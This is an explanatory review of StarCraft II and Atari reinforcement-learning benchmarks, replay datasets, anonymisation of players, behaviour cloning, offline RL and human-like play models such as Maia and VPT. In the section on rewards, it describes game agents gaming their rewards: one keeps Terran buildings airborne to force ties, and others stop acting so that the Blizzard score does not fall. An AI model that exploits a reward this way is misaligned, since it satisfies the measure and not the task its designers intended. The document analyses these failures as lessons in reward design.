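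These tests don't cover the rest of the 2017 interface. The published AlphaStar still received a list of units and could select its own units anywhere on the map, even outside the camera's view. Liu calls this a "fake camera" and argues that AlphaStar solved a sub-problem of the one SC2LE had posed. That description of the task seems right, although nobody has run the full comparison that would show how much harder the original is. Other groups also simplified the task. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source StarCraft II agent whose developers removed the camera constraint to make learning easier.

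Limits on speed have a similar problem. AlphaStar could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds. In the published games of the version that played Protoss, one of the game's three races, Liu found that it averaged 200 actions a minute against 247 for its human opponents. But people often click redundantly, and when Liu counted only actions that had an effect, AlphaStar averaged 182 a minute against 154 for its opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted notion of fairness for such matches, and settled their limits with professional players and Blizzard staff.

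The limits also changed how AlphaStar played. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *we spoke to google about their ai*, the professional player Dario Wünsch, who worked with DeepMind, recalls that before the limits its play was "a little bit degenerate". It often relied on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and its strategies became more varied once it had to act more slowly. This account fits an experiment by the AlphaStar team, in which both lowering and raising the permitted action rate made the agent weaker. Raising it may have hurt because the agent spent its training on perfecting small fights.

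### Seven mini-games and the first results

Each of SC2LE's seven practice tasks, or *mini-games*, has its own small map, reward and time limit. Vinyals and colleagues saw them mainly as basic checks that any agent should pass to have a chance at the full game. They trained three neural network designs on each one, with 100 runs per design at different settings. The table gives the average score of the best run, next to the scores of a DeepMind games tester at novice level and a professional-level player. "Random search" involved no learning. The team generated many networks with random weights, tried each for 20 games and kept the best.

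| Mini-game | Task | Random search | Best trained agent | Novice | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | Walk one marine to a marked spot, repeatedly | 25 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| CollectMineralShards | Pick up scattered minerals with two marines | 32 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | Explore a map and kill scattered enemies | 21 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| DefeatRoaches | Fight four tough enemies with nine marines | 51 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
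| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | Fight a mixed force that calls for different tactics | 55 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | Build up an economy | 2,318 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | Build an economy, then barracks, then marines | 8 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents matched or beat the novice on three of the seven mini-games. Random search also beat the novice on one of these, DefeatRoaches, which makes the agents' result there less impressive. The agents did worst where one step depends on several earlier ones. In BuildMarines, the agent has to gather minerals, build a supply depot and then build a barracks before it can train a marine. No trained agent did as well on average there as the best random network, even though the designers had made the mini-game easier by cutting its action set to the minimum.

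None of the agents won a game of full StarCraft II, even though they played the easiest built-in opponent on a single map and trained for 600 million steps, equivalent to nearly seven years of continuous play. These results are now only of historical interest because AlphaStar surpassed them within two years, though it used a different interface and a great deal of human data.

In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) ran a more controlled test of how much the interface matters. They kept the learning algorithm the same across four of the mini-games and changed the set of actions. In one version, the agent could choose any function, and the game ignored unavailable ones. In another, the code *masked* unavailable functions by setting their probability to zero, as DeepMind's agents had done. A third version also removed every function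 the task didn't need.

Masking made no difference in CollectMineralShards or DefeatRoaches, but it helped considerably in CollectMineralsAndGas, and the agent could hardly learn BuildMarines without it. Removing the unneeded functions sped up learning in CollectMineralsAndGas and raised the final score in BuildMarines. It also improved the results of an untrained agent choosing actions at random in both. A few lines of code specifying which actions are available can therefore determine whether an agent can learn BuildMarines, with no change to the game or the algorithm.

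Kanervisto and colleagues found that extra movement buttons improved results in the harder scenarios of the shooter Doom, so fewer actions aren't always better. They advise starting with the bare minimum of actions and adding more once the agent can learn.

### What the agents learned from their rewards

Vinyals and colleagues tried two rewards on the full game. The simpler one gave the agent 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. The most successful agent trained with this reward played Terran, the human faction, whose buildings can fly. A player loses only when all their buildings are gone, so the agent learned to avoid losing by keeping its buildings in the air, out of reach, until the environment declared a tie at the 30-minute limit.

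The arithmetic makes this sensible. Leaving aside the discount factor, the expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

An agent that has never won has no evidence that its chance of winning can be above zero. It can only reduce its chance of losing, which it does by flying away. The researchers made this worthwhile by setting the time limit and valuing a tie above a loss.

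The other reward was the change in the "Blizzard score", a running total that StarCraft II shows players after a game. It adds up a player's unspent resources, research, units and buildings. Because the score changes at every step, the agent gets feedback before the game ends. But most agents trained on it left their first workers mining and built nothing.

This too follows from how the score works. Mining raises the score immediately. Spending 50 minerals on a new worker leaves it unchanged, because the worker counts for what it cost, and the benefit comes only later as the worker mines. An inexperienced agent that gives orders more or less at random is likely to pull workers away from the minerals, which lowers its income immediately, so the easiest way for it to improve is to stop giving orders.

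A strong player would do well on both rewards, and neither is wrong in itself. The agents ended up with these strategies because the reward offered a small gain that was easy to reach, and they couldn't explore far enough to find the larger one.

### Atari as a mathematical problem

Atari looks like a much simpler case, with one screen, one joystick and one score. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows that its interface hides a surprising number of decisions as well. Researchers define RL algorithms for a mathematical object called a Markov decision process,

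$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{A}, \rho_0, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P} \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states, $\mathcal{R}$ the reward function and $\mathcal{P}$ the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They then test the algorithms on software such as ALE. Castro, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that papers must state how the software maps to the mathematics, because otherwise nobody can tell what a result depends on or whether it will carry over to another problem.

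Castro finds that common practice with ALE departs from every part of the obvious mapping, in which each screen is a state, each joystick position is an action and the emulator supplies $\mathcal{P}$.

By default, the software repeats each action for four frames, merges the last two into one image, and stacks the four latest images, as DQN did. In Castro's tests, changing the number of repeated frames or stacked images had a large effect on DQN's scores. Stacking would be pointless if a single screen showed the whole state, so ALE is better described as a *partially observable* process, in which the agent receives observations and must infer the state from them.

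Most libraries drop the joystick actions that do nothing in a particular game, which leaves 8 of the 18 in the shooting game Phoenix. Breakout has changed more, because ALE replaced its original paddle controller, a dial that moves smoothly, with separate "left" and "right" actions. Castro found that the choice of action set can change DQN's results a lot. Kanervisto and colleagues saw no clear difference on average over six Atari games with another algorithm, so the effect seems to vary with the game and the method.

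The console is deterministic, so an agent could memorise one sequence of actions. To prevent this, Mnih and colleagues began each game with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30. Most software still does this, and a later option called sticky actions adds more randomness.

The usual code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so that one set of training settings works across games with very different scoring. Every brick in Breakout then earns the agent the same reward, whatever its colour, and in other games scoring 1 point earns the same reward as scoring 1,000.

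*Transitions.* Some libraries treat each lost life as the end of the game during training, while others wait until all the lives are gone. Castro found that this setting can have a large effect on scores. Ending the game at each lost life is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Two researchers who report results on Breakout using default settings may therefore have trained their agents on different problems.

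Even the goal is ambiguous, because agents learn to maximise a discounted return but papers report the undiscounted total. Castro asks researchers to state the discount factors used for training and evaluation, the length of the experiment, and which games they used for tuning and which for testing.

### How far outsiders set the difficulty

All these decisions bear on the SC2LE paper's claim that outsiders set a game's difficulty. Castro makes the same claim about ALE and regrets that many newer environments come from RL researchers, who may build their own expectations into them.

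The claim holds for the rules. Blizzard decided what a marine costs and how far it can shoot, and no laboratory changed those rules to help an agent. In the 2017 results, the team's agents lost or tied every full game, which also suggests that the team had not made the task easy for its own methods.

But the same team decided nearly everything else about the task. Its paper lists four simplifications: processed observations, simplified actions, lock-step play, and the built-in AI as the only opponent. It also says that the real challenge is to beat the best players while playing from the rendered picture under strict time limits, and that later releases might move that way. This partly happened. PySC2 gained a rendered view, which *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) lists as one of three ways to play, along with feature layers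 and the raw interface. AlphaStar played people in real time. But DeepMind's main effort moved away from the original goal on perception and control.

The dates suggest that the agent influenced the interface. According to Liu, PySC2 had no raw observations in August 2017, gained them in June 2018, and gained raw actions only in September 2019, shortly before the final AlphaStar paper. PySC2's documentation confirms that DeepMind extended the code that converts observations and actions while developing AlphaStar, and released that code afterwards. This is ordinary engineering, and sharing it was useful to others, but an outside designer was supposed to prevent this kind of adjustment. Although the opponent and the rules were external, the people building the agent could still change how it saw the game and gave orders.

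The name "StarCraft II" is therefore too vague to identify a benchmark. Researchers who followed Castro's advice would also report the game version, the interface, any camera restriction, the action rate, the reward and the opponent.

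## What a replay dataset contains and how it is made usable

The game version matters even more for records of human play, because a StarCraft II replay is a list of the players' actions that only the matching version of the game can turn back into a match. Downloaded replays still need a lot of work before an agent can learn from them.

### Inputs, states and video

A StarCraft II replay is an *input log* that stores a match's starting conditions and every command the human players gave, with the time of each. If the game engine starts from the same conditions and receives the same commands at the same times, it produces the same match. *What is in a Replay?*, from the documentation for the open-source replay-reading library sc2reader, explains that the log leaves out the game state because the engine can recreate it. The log also leaves out the commands of computer-controlled players, since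 the engine generates them again.

Some research needs only the input log, which shows the order in which a player gave commands and how quickly. Since version 2.0.4, StarCraft II replays have also included a short record of important events for people who analyse games. Behaviour cloning also needs the situations in which the players acted, but an input log has only the actions.

A *state dump* lists the units on the map at each recorded moment, with their positions, health and other properties. Researchers can train on it without running the game, and it contains enough information for tasks such as predicting where an army will go next. However, it can be dozens of times larger than the logs it came from.

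Video is the easiest record to find, and it exists even for games that don't save replays. A model can learn from it what a game looks like and what tends to happen next. For behaviour cloning, someone must also record the player's inputs, as Medal's app does, or estimate them afterwards. Even then, the video shows only what was on the screen. Re-running an input log can also recover what was off-screen, such as an army outside the camera's view.

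### How a replay stops working

*STARDATA* (Lin, Gehring and colleagues, 2017) describes how a Brood War replay can go wrong when it runs in the wrong version of the game. Suppose an update has made one type of unit slightly weaker, and a player loses a battle in the re-run that they won in the original match. The recorded orders still direct an army that no longer exists, and the game stalls or continues without progress until one player leaves. The engine doesn't necessarily report an error, so a careless researcher could train an agent on the result.

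Blizzard kept old versions of StarCraft II so that players could still watch old replays. Its *Replay Feature Update with Patch 2.0.10* told players that the update would make earlier replays incompatible, but that the game would automatically load each one in the version it came from. This works only as long as the studio supports the old versions. Kotaku Australia's *StarCraft II's New Patch Won't Support Old Replays* reported that a later update, shortly before the 2015 expansion Legacy of the Void, would end support for old replays because Blizzard had changed its file format.

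Blizzard's delays in updating the Linux version also mean that a replay can work on a fan's Windows computer but be unusable on a research cluster. If nobody keeps the matching engine, most of the information in the log is inaccessible. A state dump avoids this problem because it stays readable after the game has changed.

### The cost of recovering the states

STARDATA contains game states from 65,646 Brood War matches between people. Lin and colleagues at Facebook re-ran each match and saved the full state every three frames, or about eight times a second, which is frequent enough to study how players control single units in a fight. Compression reduced the saved states from roughly 14 terabytes to 365 gigabytes, a factor of 38, partly by storing only what changed from one saved frame to the next. The compressed states still take up about 66 times as much space as the original replays,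 which total 5.5 gigabytes.

Many of the matches came from a website that accepted any upload, so Lin and colleagues had to remove corrupt games. They dropped all matches from before 25 November 2008, when version 1.16 came out. They also dropped matches where the players used less than 70% of their resources in the second half of the game. Resources tend to pile up when players give orders to units that don't exist in a corrupt replay, or when they are only testing an idea. Beginners also let resources pile up, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule removes some of their real matches.

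*Carefully Structured Compression* (Ferenczi, Newbury and colleagues, 2024) reports how long it takes to convert StarCraft II replays into saved game states. The engine took about 44 seconds to re-run a match of median length when its output was discarded, and 47 seconds when the states were saved. With 16 copies running at once on a 16-core desktop processor, each match took 87 seconds, so the machine finished one about every five and a half seconds. Converting Blizzard's replays from version 4.9.2 took about a month. Reading both players' data for a converted match from disk takes about a tenth of a second.

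Ferenczi and colleagues also made the files smaller by changing the order of the data. They recorded one property of one unit for the whole match before going on to the next unit, rather than recording every unit at one moment and then every unit at the next. A building never moves, so its position becomes a long run of identical numbers, which standard compression software shortens to almost nothing. In their test of 20 matches, the new order reduced the unit data from 75.8 megabytes to 21.8 megabytes.

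With this and other changes, the full converted set came to 1 terabyte. The team estimates that DeepMind's conversion software, released with *AlphaStar Unplugged*, would have produced about 10 terabytes and taken more than twice as long. Each copy of DeepMind's software typically uses 8 gigabytes of memory, but ordinary research machines have about 4 gigabytes per processor core, so half the cores would go unused.

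DeepMind published its software but not the converted data, so anyone who wants to use its dataset has to repeat the whole conversion. Ferenczi and colleagues say this makes the barrier to entry very high for other researchers. The Monash team put both its software and a converted set of tournament matches online, but with its format a program has to decompress a whole match even if it needs only a few seconds of it.

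### From 20 million games to 3.5 billion observations

*AlphaStar Unplugged* shows that filtering can remove much of a released dataset before training starts. DeepMind began with all the games in Blizzard's public replay packs and selected from them in stages.

| Stage | What remains | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Public replay packs | About 20 million games | |
| Keep versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2 | Nearly 5 million games | Three-quarters of the games, good and bad alike |
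| Keep players above 3500 MMR | About 1.4 million games | Games by the weaker 78% of players |
| Treat each player's side as a separate episode | 2.8 million episodes | Nothing |
| Keep only the moments when the player acted | 3.5 billion observations | About eleven of every twelve game steps |

DeepMind filtered the public StarCraft II games by game version and player skill, which left only 7% of them. It gives "technical reasons" for restricting the versions. The versions it kept include two slightly different sets of rules, which the team judged similar enough to combine. StarCraft II ranks players' skill by matchmaking rating (MMR), which runs from roughly 0 to 7000. The skill filter keeps the top 22% of players but about 28% of the games, probably because better players play more often.

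An average game lasts about 11 minutes, or 15,000 steps of the engine, so the dataset covers

$$1.4 \text{ million games} \times 15{,}000 \text{ steps} = 21 \text{ billion steps},$$

which is around 30 years of play. In most of those steps, the player does nothing. DeepMind kept an observation only when the player acted, along with the number of steps until the next action, so that an agent can also learn when to act. This makes each episode 12 times shorter. Each game also counts twice, once from each side:

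$$2.8 \text{ million episodes} \times \frac{15{,}000}{12} = 3.5 \text{ billion observations}.$$

The last stage discards little that behaviour cloning needs, but it would be a poor choice for other purposes. For example, a researcher modelling how a battle develops between orders would do better with states at regular intervals, as in STARDATA.

### How skews reach the agent

DeepMind and Blizzard first released only about 65,000 StarCraft II replays in 2017. The SC2LE paper used 800,000 for its experiments. Under one percent of these games were at Masters level, near the top of the game's league system.

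The mathematics of behaviour cloning shows how such proportions affect an agent. Training adjusts the network's predicted probabilities $\hat\mu$ to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log \hat\mu(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the player took in situation $s_t$. The loss is lowest when the network gives each action the probability with which it occurs in the data. If several groups of players reach the same situation, the best prediction is therefore a weighted average,

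$$\hat\mu(a \mid s) = \sum_k w_k(s)\, \mu_k(a \mid s),$$

where $\mu_k$ describes how group $k$ plays and $w_k(s)$ is that group's share of the data in situation $s$. Suppose Masters players supply one percent of the data for a situation and respond to it in a way nobody else does. A perfectly trained agent will then play the Masters response one time in a hundred.

An agent trained to imitate many players learns what *AlphaStar Unplugged* calls a "smoothed version" of all their ways of playing, which can be worse than any one of them. If half the players attack early and the other half build up their economy, an agent that chooses between the two strategies again at every step may do both badly.

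Camera movements make up 43% of the actions in the same data, so a program that always predicted "move the camera" would be right about the type of action 43% of the time without having learned anything about StarCraft. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a network has learned the rare decisions that win games. An agent that copies people faithfully will also spend a large share of its actions moving the camera.

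Removing weaker players from a replay dataset raises the average skill but leaves less data. When DeepMind trained only on players above 6000 MMR, 64,894 episodes remained, and the agent won 65% of its games against a built-in opponent instead of 84%. Training on everything first and then briefly on wins by the best players worked better. DeepMind also gave the network each player's MMR as an input during training and set it to the highest value when the agent played. The network can then learn that strong and weak players act differently, although it still has few examples of the strongest players.

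Offline reinforcement learning uses the result of each game as a reward, which is misleading when skill varies between games. A beginner who beats another beginner receives 1, while a professional who loses to another professional receives −1 despite playing far better than the beginner.

Replay data can be skewed by map and matchup as well as by skill. In STARDATA, 19,817 of the 65,646 games were played on a single map, Fighting Spirit, and there are about seven times as many Protoss against Zerg games as Terran against Terran games. An agent trained on this data gets far more examples of some parts of the game than others because people preferred to play them.

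### Tournament replays and the people who maintain them

Tournament replays contain expert play, which is rare in ordinary ranked games. Organisers often publish the files after an event so that fans and other players can study them. For *SC2EGSet*, Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022) searched for these files by hand and collected replays from 55 tournaments held from 2016 to 2022.

The team published the collection in two forms. SC2ReSet contains the original replay files, and SC2EGSet contains 17,895 matches in a text format that most programming languages can read. The team made SC2EGSet by extracting the data already in the replay files, without running StarCraft II. This takes much less computation than the method used for STARDATA and requires no old copies of the game. But SC2EGSet lacks the units' exact positions, so it suits research on players' economies or the speed of their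 actions better than research on battles. Anyone who needs the positions can re-run the replays in SC2ReSet if they have the right versions of the game.

Białecki and colleagues chose not to filter the matches, so a few may have ended early or not counted towards the tournament. The collection is also small, with just over one percent as many games as *AlphaStar Unplugged*, and includes only tournaments whose organisers shared their files.

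The software behind both sets, described in *SC2Tools* (Białecki, Białecki and colleagues, 2026), consists of four programs that researchers can use together or separately. The programs organise the downloaded files, extract the data, optionally replace players' names, and load the results into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The extraction program can also check a replay for damage by comparing details that the file stores in more than one place, such as the map name.

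Before SC2Tools, according to Białecki and colleagues, researchers had to write their own programs to extract this data. Białecki and colleagues had in mind psychologists, social scientists and biomechanics researchers, many of whom can't program well enough to do that. With SC2Tools, a psychology laboratory could ask volunteers to play StarCraft II, collect the replay files and have a table of each person's actions the same day, without a computing cluster or an engineer. Such a group still couldn't train a strong agent, but many questions about how people play don't require one.

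Very few people do this work. The SC2Tools team has five members, most of them connected to universities in Warsaw, and reports no significant financial support. The 2022 dataset paper was self-funded. The team relies on an earlier open-source program to read replay files, and thanks Timo Ewalds of DeepMind for help with technical questions. The download page for *SC2EGSet* (2025) lists a new version from 5 December 2025, under a licence that no longer rules out commercial use.

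Ferenczi and colleagues note that the API for an older collection of 7,649 StarCraft matches is no longer available. After a company releases replays, someone has to keep updating the software that reads them. In StarCraft II, this work has largely fallen to academics with little or no funding.

### Removing names and recognising players

SC2Tools includes an optional program that returns an identifier to replace a player's nickname in replays that Blizzard hasn't already anonymised (Białecki, Białecki and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The 2026 paper fairly calls these identifiers "weakly anonymized", since they can't disguise how a person plays.

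Researchers have been recognising StarCraft II players from their replays for more than a decade. In *Player Identification from RTS Game Replays*, Liu, Ballinger and Louis trained standard machine-learning programs to pick out a particular player from features of their games. In *Identifying Avatar Aliases in Starcraft 2*, Cavadenti, Codocedo and colleagues (2015) tried to identify professionals who practise under false names so that future opponents won't recognise them. They trained a program to predict which account had played each game, then looked for pairs of accounts that it kept confusing, since these may well belong to the same person.

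These programs learned to recognise particular accounts. *Automatic Player Identification in Dota 2* (2020) describes a more general program that judges whether the same person played two matches and doesn't need retraining for each new group of players.

The most recent results come from the shooter Counter-Strike 2. *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program meant to help game companies notice when someone else is using a player's account. Zhang tested it on people who were not in its training data and measured the results by AUC, the probability that the program scores a random pair of matches by the same person higher than a random pair by different people. Chance would give 0.5. The program reached 0.926 on a set of 3,570 matches and 0.956 on 539 professional matches. On the larger set, the AUC rose to 0.982 when the program could compare a new match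 with ten earlier ones from an account. The most revealing features were small habits of aiming and movement, which players would find hard to disguise.

An AUC of 0.982 is still well below what is needed to identify an anonymous player. If one anonymous match were compared with 10,000 accounts, on average about 180 of the wrong accounts (1.8%) would score higher than the right one. Players may also be harder to identify in StarCraft II than in Counter-Strike, since the earlier StarCraft work relied more on strategy than on fine mouse movements.

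Professionals are more exposed than this calculation suggests. Their tournament replays are public and carry their names, so anyone can learn how they play. *AlphaStar Unplugged* also keeps each player's MMR because it is useful for training, and very few people have an MMR near the top of the scale. Someone looking for a particular professional's practice games in the anonymised packs could therefore use MMR to narrow the search to a short list of candidates. The risk is much lower for players with no public games under their own names.

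Stronger anonymisation would mean blurring the timing and order of players' actions, which are exactly what behaviour cloning needs.

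## What researchers have done with records of human play

Behaviour cloning is the most direct use of human replays, and most other uses build on it. Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning (RL) to fixed sets of replays, built models that play like people of a given skill, and trained models on video with no record of the players' inputs.

### First predictions from StarCraft II replays

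The SC2LE team tested its StarCraft II replays by training a neural network on them to predict both the winner of a game and the player's next action. The network had no memory, and its input was a single moment of the game, limited to what the player could see. The team held back a tenth of the games for testing.

The network predicted the winner no better than chance before the two-minute mark, but it was right 65% of the time by minute 15. Predicting the winner is hard because a hidden enemy army can make a losing position look safe. Even professional commentators, who can see both sides, often get the winner wrong. A good prediction could give an agent feedback long before the game ends.

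For the second task, the team cut each game into windows of 8 frames. The network had to predict the type of the first action in each window, or "no action" if the player did nothing. It was right about 38% of the time, against 4% for a network with random weights. A program that always gives the same answer is a harder comparison. If a fraction $f$ of the windows contain an action, and 43% of those are camera movements, always answering "move the camera" is right $0.43f$ of the time and always answering "no action" is right $1-f$ of the time. The larger of the two is always at least 30%, so the network beats the better answer by at most about 8 percentage points. The network did worse on locations, where its best version picked the exact cell on the screen 10.5% of the time.

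The more replays the cloned network trained on, the more army units it built when it played. In the full game, with every action available, it also built more marines than any of the RL agents trained specifically on the BuildMarines mini-game. The replays contained many examples of the sequence of steps those agents had failed to find.

### What AlphaStar lost without replays

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent from 2019, began with behaviour cloning. Its network predicts the parts of each order in turn, so the cloning loss adds up over the parts $l$ as well as over the moments $t$:

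$$L = -\sum_t \sum_l \log \hat\mu\left(a_t^l \mid a_t^{<l}, s_t\right).$$

Language models train in much the same way, with words in place of the parts of an order.

Cloning alone produced a decent player. In anonymous online games, the cloned AlphaStar reached an average MMR of 3,699, higher than 84% of human players. An earlier version had beaten the built-in "Elite" bot in 95% of games, according to DeepMind (2019). A second round of cloning, on players above 6,200 MMR, raised the win rate against the Elite bot by nine percentage points, according to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). *TStarBot-X* followed the same two stages, with 43 hours of cloning and then fine-tuning on only 1,500 replays that had at least one strong player. Its agent won 90% of games against the same bot.

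AlphaStar then improved through RL in a "league", a collection of agents that played one another and grew to almost 900. Vinyals and colleagues kept using the human data at this stage because they expected that an agent trained without it would get stuck. For example, if an agent has learned to fight well with ground units, its first clumsy attempts to build aircraft will lose games, so RL makes it less likely to try again. It would have to build aircraft and use them well over thousands of steps to discover that they are worth having, and it is very unlikely to do that by chance.

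The human data helped with this in three ways. Each agent started from the cloned network. It also paid a penalty for moving away from the cloned network's behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one common form is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\mu) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\mu(a \mid s)}.$$

This is zero when the agent $\pi$ chooses each action with the same probability as the clone $\hat\mu$, and it grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. Some agents also received a summary of the strategy in one human game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings, and earned extra reward for following it.

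Vinyals and colleagues tested these ingredients by adding them one at a time. They reported the results as Elo ratings, where a player who leads by $d$ points has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. A bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning, with no RL | 936 |
| RL that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
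| The same, with strategy summaries | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data rated below the game's "very easy" bot, which rated 418. Starting RL from the clone of human play produced an agent only 84 points above the clone itself, equivalent to winning about 62% of games against it. Adding the penalty, which kept the agent from drifting away from human play, gained another 380 points, so most of the benefit of RL appeared only with the penalty in place.

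The test covered one map and one matchup, and training was limited to 10 billion steps, far fewer than in the full run. An agent without replays might have improved with much more training, but 149 is so low that moderately more training seems very unlikely to have been enough.

The finished agents trained for 44 days and reached matchmaking ratings (MMR) between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race they played, which placed them above 99.8% of ranked players. Their opponents did not know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation doesn't measure how the agents would do against someone who played them repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

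### Learning from replays with no new games

DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged* measures how strong an agent can become by training only on a fixed dataset of replays. The agent may play games to test its strength, but it can't learn from them. One agent has to play all three races on all ten maps, whereas AlphaStar had a separate agent for each race. After training, each agent plays six reference agents and the "very hard" bot, the strongest built-in bot without unfair advantages.

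Testing offline reinforcement learning (RL) on human play in StarCraft II would not have been possible without Blizzard's replays. Earlier offline RL benchmarks mostly used simple environments and data generated by other RL agents. Several methods did well on those benchmarks, but none of them beat plain behavior cloning, which trains an agent to imitate the recorded players, on StarCraft II. The cloned agent won 84% of its games against the "very hard" bot.

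The worst failure was an offline version of DQN, the method developed for Atari, which won no games. DQN updates its estimates using the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, which is the $\max$ in the Bellman equation. The replays cover only a tiny part of what an agent could do, so the network must estimate the value of everything else, and some estimates will be too high. The $\max$ selects these overestimates, and training spreads them to earlier moments. An offline agent can't correct them by playing. DeepMind's version failed even though it estimated values only for the type of action, which reduced the number of choices from $10^{26}$ to several hundred.

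Four methods with safeguards against this problem won 83% to 84% of their games, no better than the clone. Another method gave the network each game's result as an extra input during training and always set that input to "win" when the agent played. The input seemed to have no effect. DeepMind's team suggests that a game's result depends too much on the opponent to provide much information about any one action. The team acknowledges that it may have missed changes that would have made some of these methods work.

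The successful agents all follow a two-step recipe. The first step is to clone the players and also train a value function $V^\mu(s)$, which predicts the result $r$ of the game from the situation, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(V^\mu(s_t) - r\right)^2.$$

$V^\mu$ estimates what happens if people play on as they usually do, so it never has to rate an action that nobody took.

The second step uses $V^\mu$ to improve the clone. One way is called offline actor-critic, and it looks at how the prediction changes after each recorded action:

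$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t).$$

Results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a player attacks and the predicted result rises from −0.2 to 0.1, then $\delta_t$ is about 0.3, and training makes the agent more likely to attack in similar situations. The value function has to stay fixed, because when the team let it change along with the agent, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the agent moved further from the human data. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires playing games, which the rules forbid for this purpose.

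The other way leaves the clone unchanged and searches ahead during play. The agent samples several actions from the clone, uses a learned model to predict where they lead, and rates the outcomes with the value function. Search worked well during play, but when the team also used it to produce training targets, the agent ended up repeating a few overrated actions.

| Agent | Elo rating | Wins against the very hard bot |
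|---|---|---|
| Earlier AlphaStar clone, trained on all races | 1171 | 75% |
| New clone | 1380 | 88% |
| New clone, fine-tuned on wins by top players | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Clone with search during play | 1578 | 95% |
| Final AlphaStar, with online play | 2968 | 100% |

These figures reflect a small adjustment during play that makes each agent choose its most likely actions more often, which raises the new clone's figure from 84% to 88%.

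The paper's headline result is that the best offline agents beat the earlier AlphaStar clone in 90% to 93% of games. About half of that improvement comes from the team's better tuning of the clone, not from offline RL. The new clone is 209 points ahead of the old one, and search adds another 198. The lead over the fine-tuned clone, which copied all players and then the winners, is only 93 points, or a win rate of about 63%. Offline RL therefore helps, but imitation accounts for most of the improvement. All of these agents are far weaker than the final AlphaStar, which used several orders of magnitude more computing power.

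Behavior cloning on a tenth of the episodes, with each repeated more often, gave nearly the same win rate as cloning on all of them, which should interest groups with little storage. Performance fell considerably with less than a tenth of the episodes.

### Predicting what people will do

Maia, a family of chess programs from 2020, tries to play the move that a person of a given strength would play, including the bad ones. Researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell University and Microsoft Research built it using games from Lichess, a free chess site run by a nonprofit. Lichess publishes its rated games, now several billion, and lets anyone use them for any purpose, which makes them much more open than Blizzard's replays.

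The Maia team used behaviour cloning to train nine neural networks, each on 12 million chess games between players in one rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. The team measured *move-matching*, the share of positions in which a program picks the move the person played. Each network did best on players near its own band, and the best scores were just over 50%. Stockfish, an engine that easily beats any human, matched about 40% of moves at best, because it looks for the strongest move, which most people don't find. A score near 100% is unrealistic, since many positions offer several reasonable moves and the same player might choose differently another day.

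Maia-2, from 2024, replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs, so its predictions change gradually with skill. Allie, a 2024 program from Carnegie Mellon University, also learned from Lichess games and predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign.

A cloned model of strong players tends to play worse than the players themselves, who calculate ahead while the model doesn't. Adding ordinary search makes it stronger but less human. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a compromise that uses the same KL divergence as AlphaStar, but at playing time. If $\tau$ is the cloned policy and $Q(a)$ is the value that search gives to move $a$, the program chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

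$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \quad\text{which gives}\quad \pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people play move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, and B scores 0.1 higher in the search. With $\lambda = 1$, the program plays B about 42% of the time and still behaves much like a person. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it plays B 64% of the time. In chess and Go, this kind of search both predicted human moves and played better than cloning alone, probably because good players search too, so a little search brings the model closer to them.

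Models of human play matter most in games where an agent has to work with people. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, used a form of this modeling because an agent that plans for perfect play from everyone will wrongly predict what its human allies do.

### Learning from Minecraft videos

StarCraft replays and chess records contain every action, but most recorded play is ordinary video without a full record of the actions. Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them, became the main game in which researchers tested ways to use such video.

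The 2019 MineRL dataset contains over 60 million frames of Minecraft play, each with the player's inputs. A team led from Carnegie Mellon collected them by recording volunteers on a Minecraft server. The team then held a competition to train an agent to mine a diamond, which requires many earlier steps, with limits on computing and on how much the agent could play. No entrant succeeded in the first year.

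OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), from 2022, needed labels for only a small part of its data. OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their inputs, then used the recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers what the player pressed at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than behaviour cloning, which requires a network to predict the player's next action from the past alone. If the player opens a door, for example, the inverse dynamics model has the next frame, which shows the door open.

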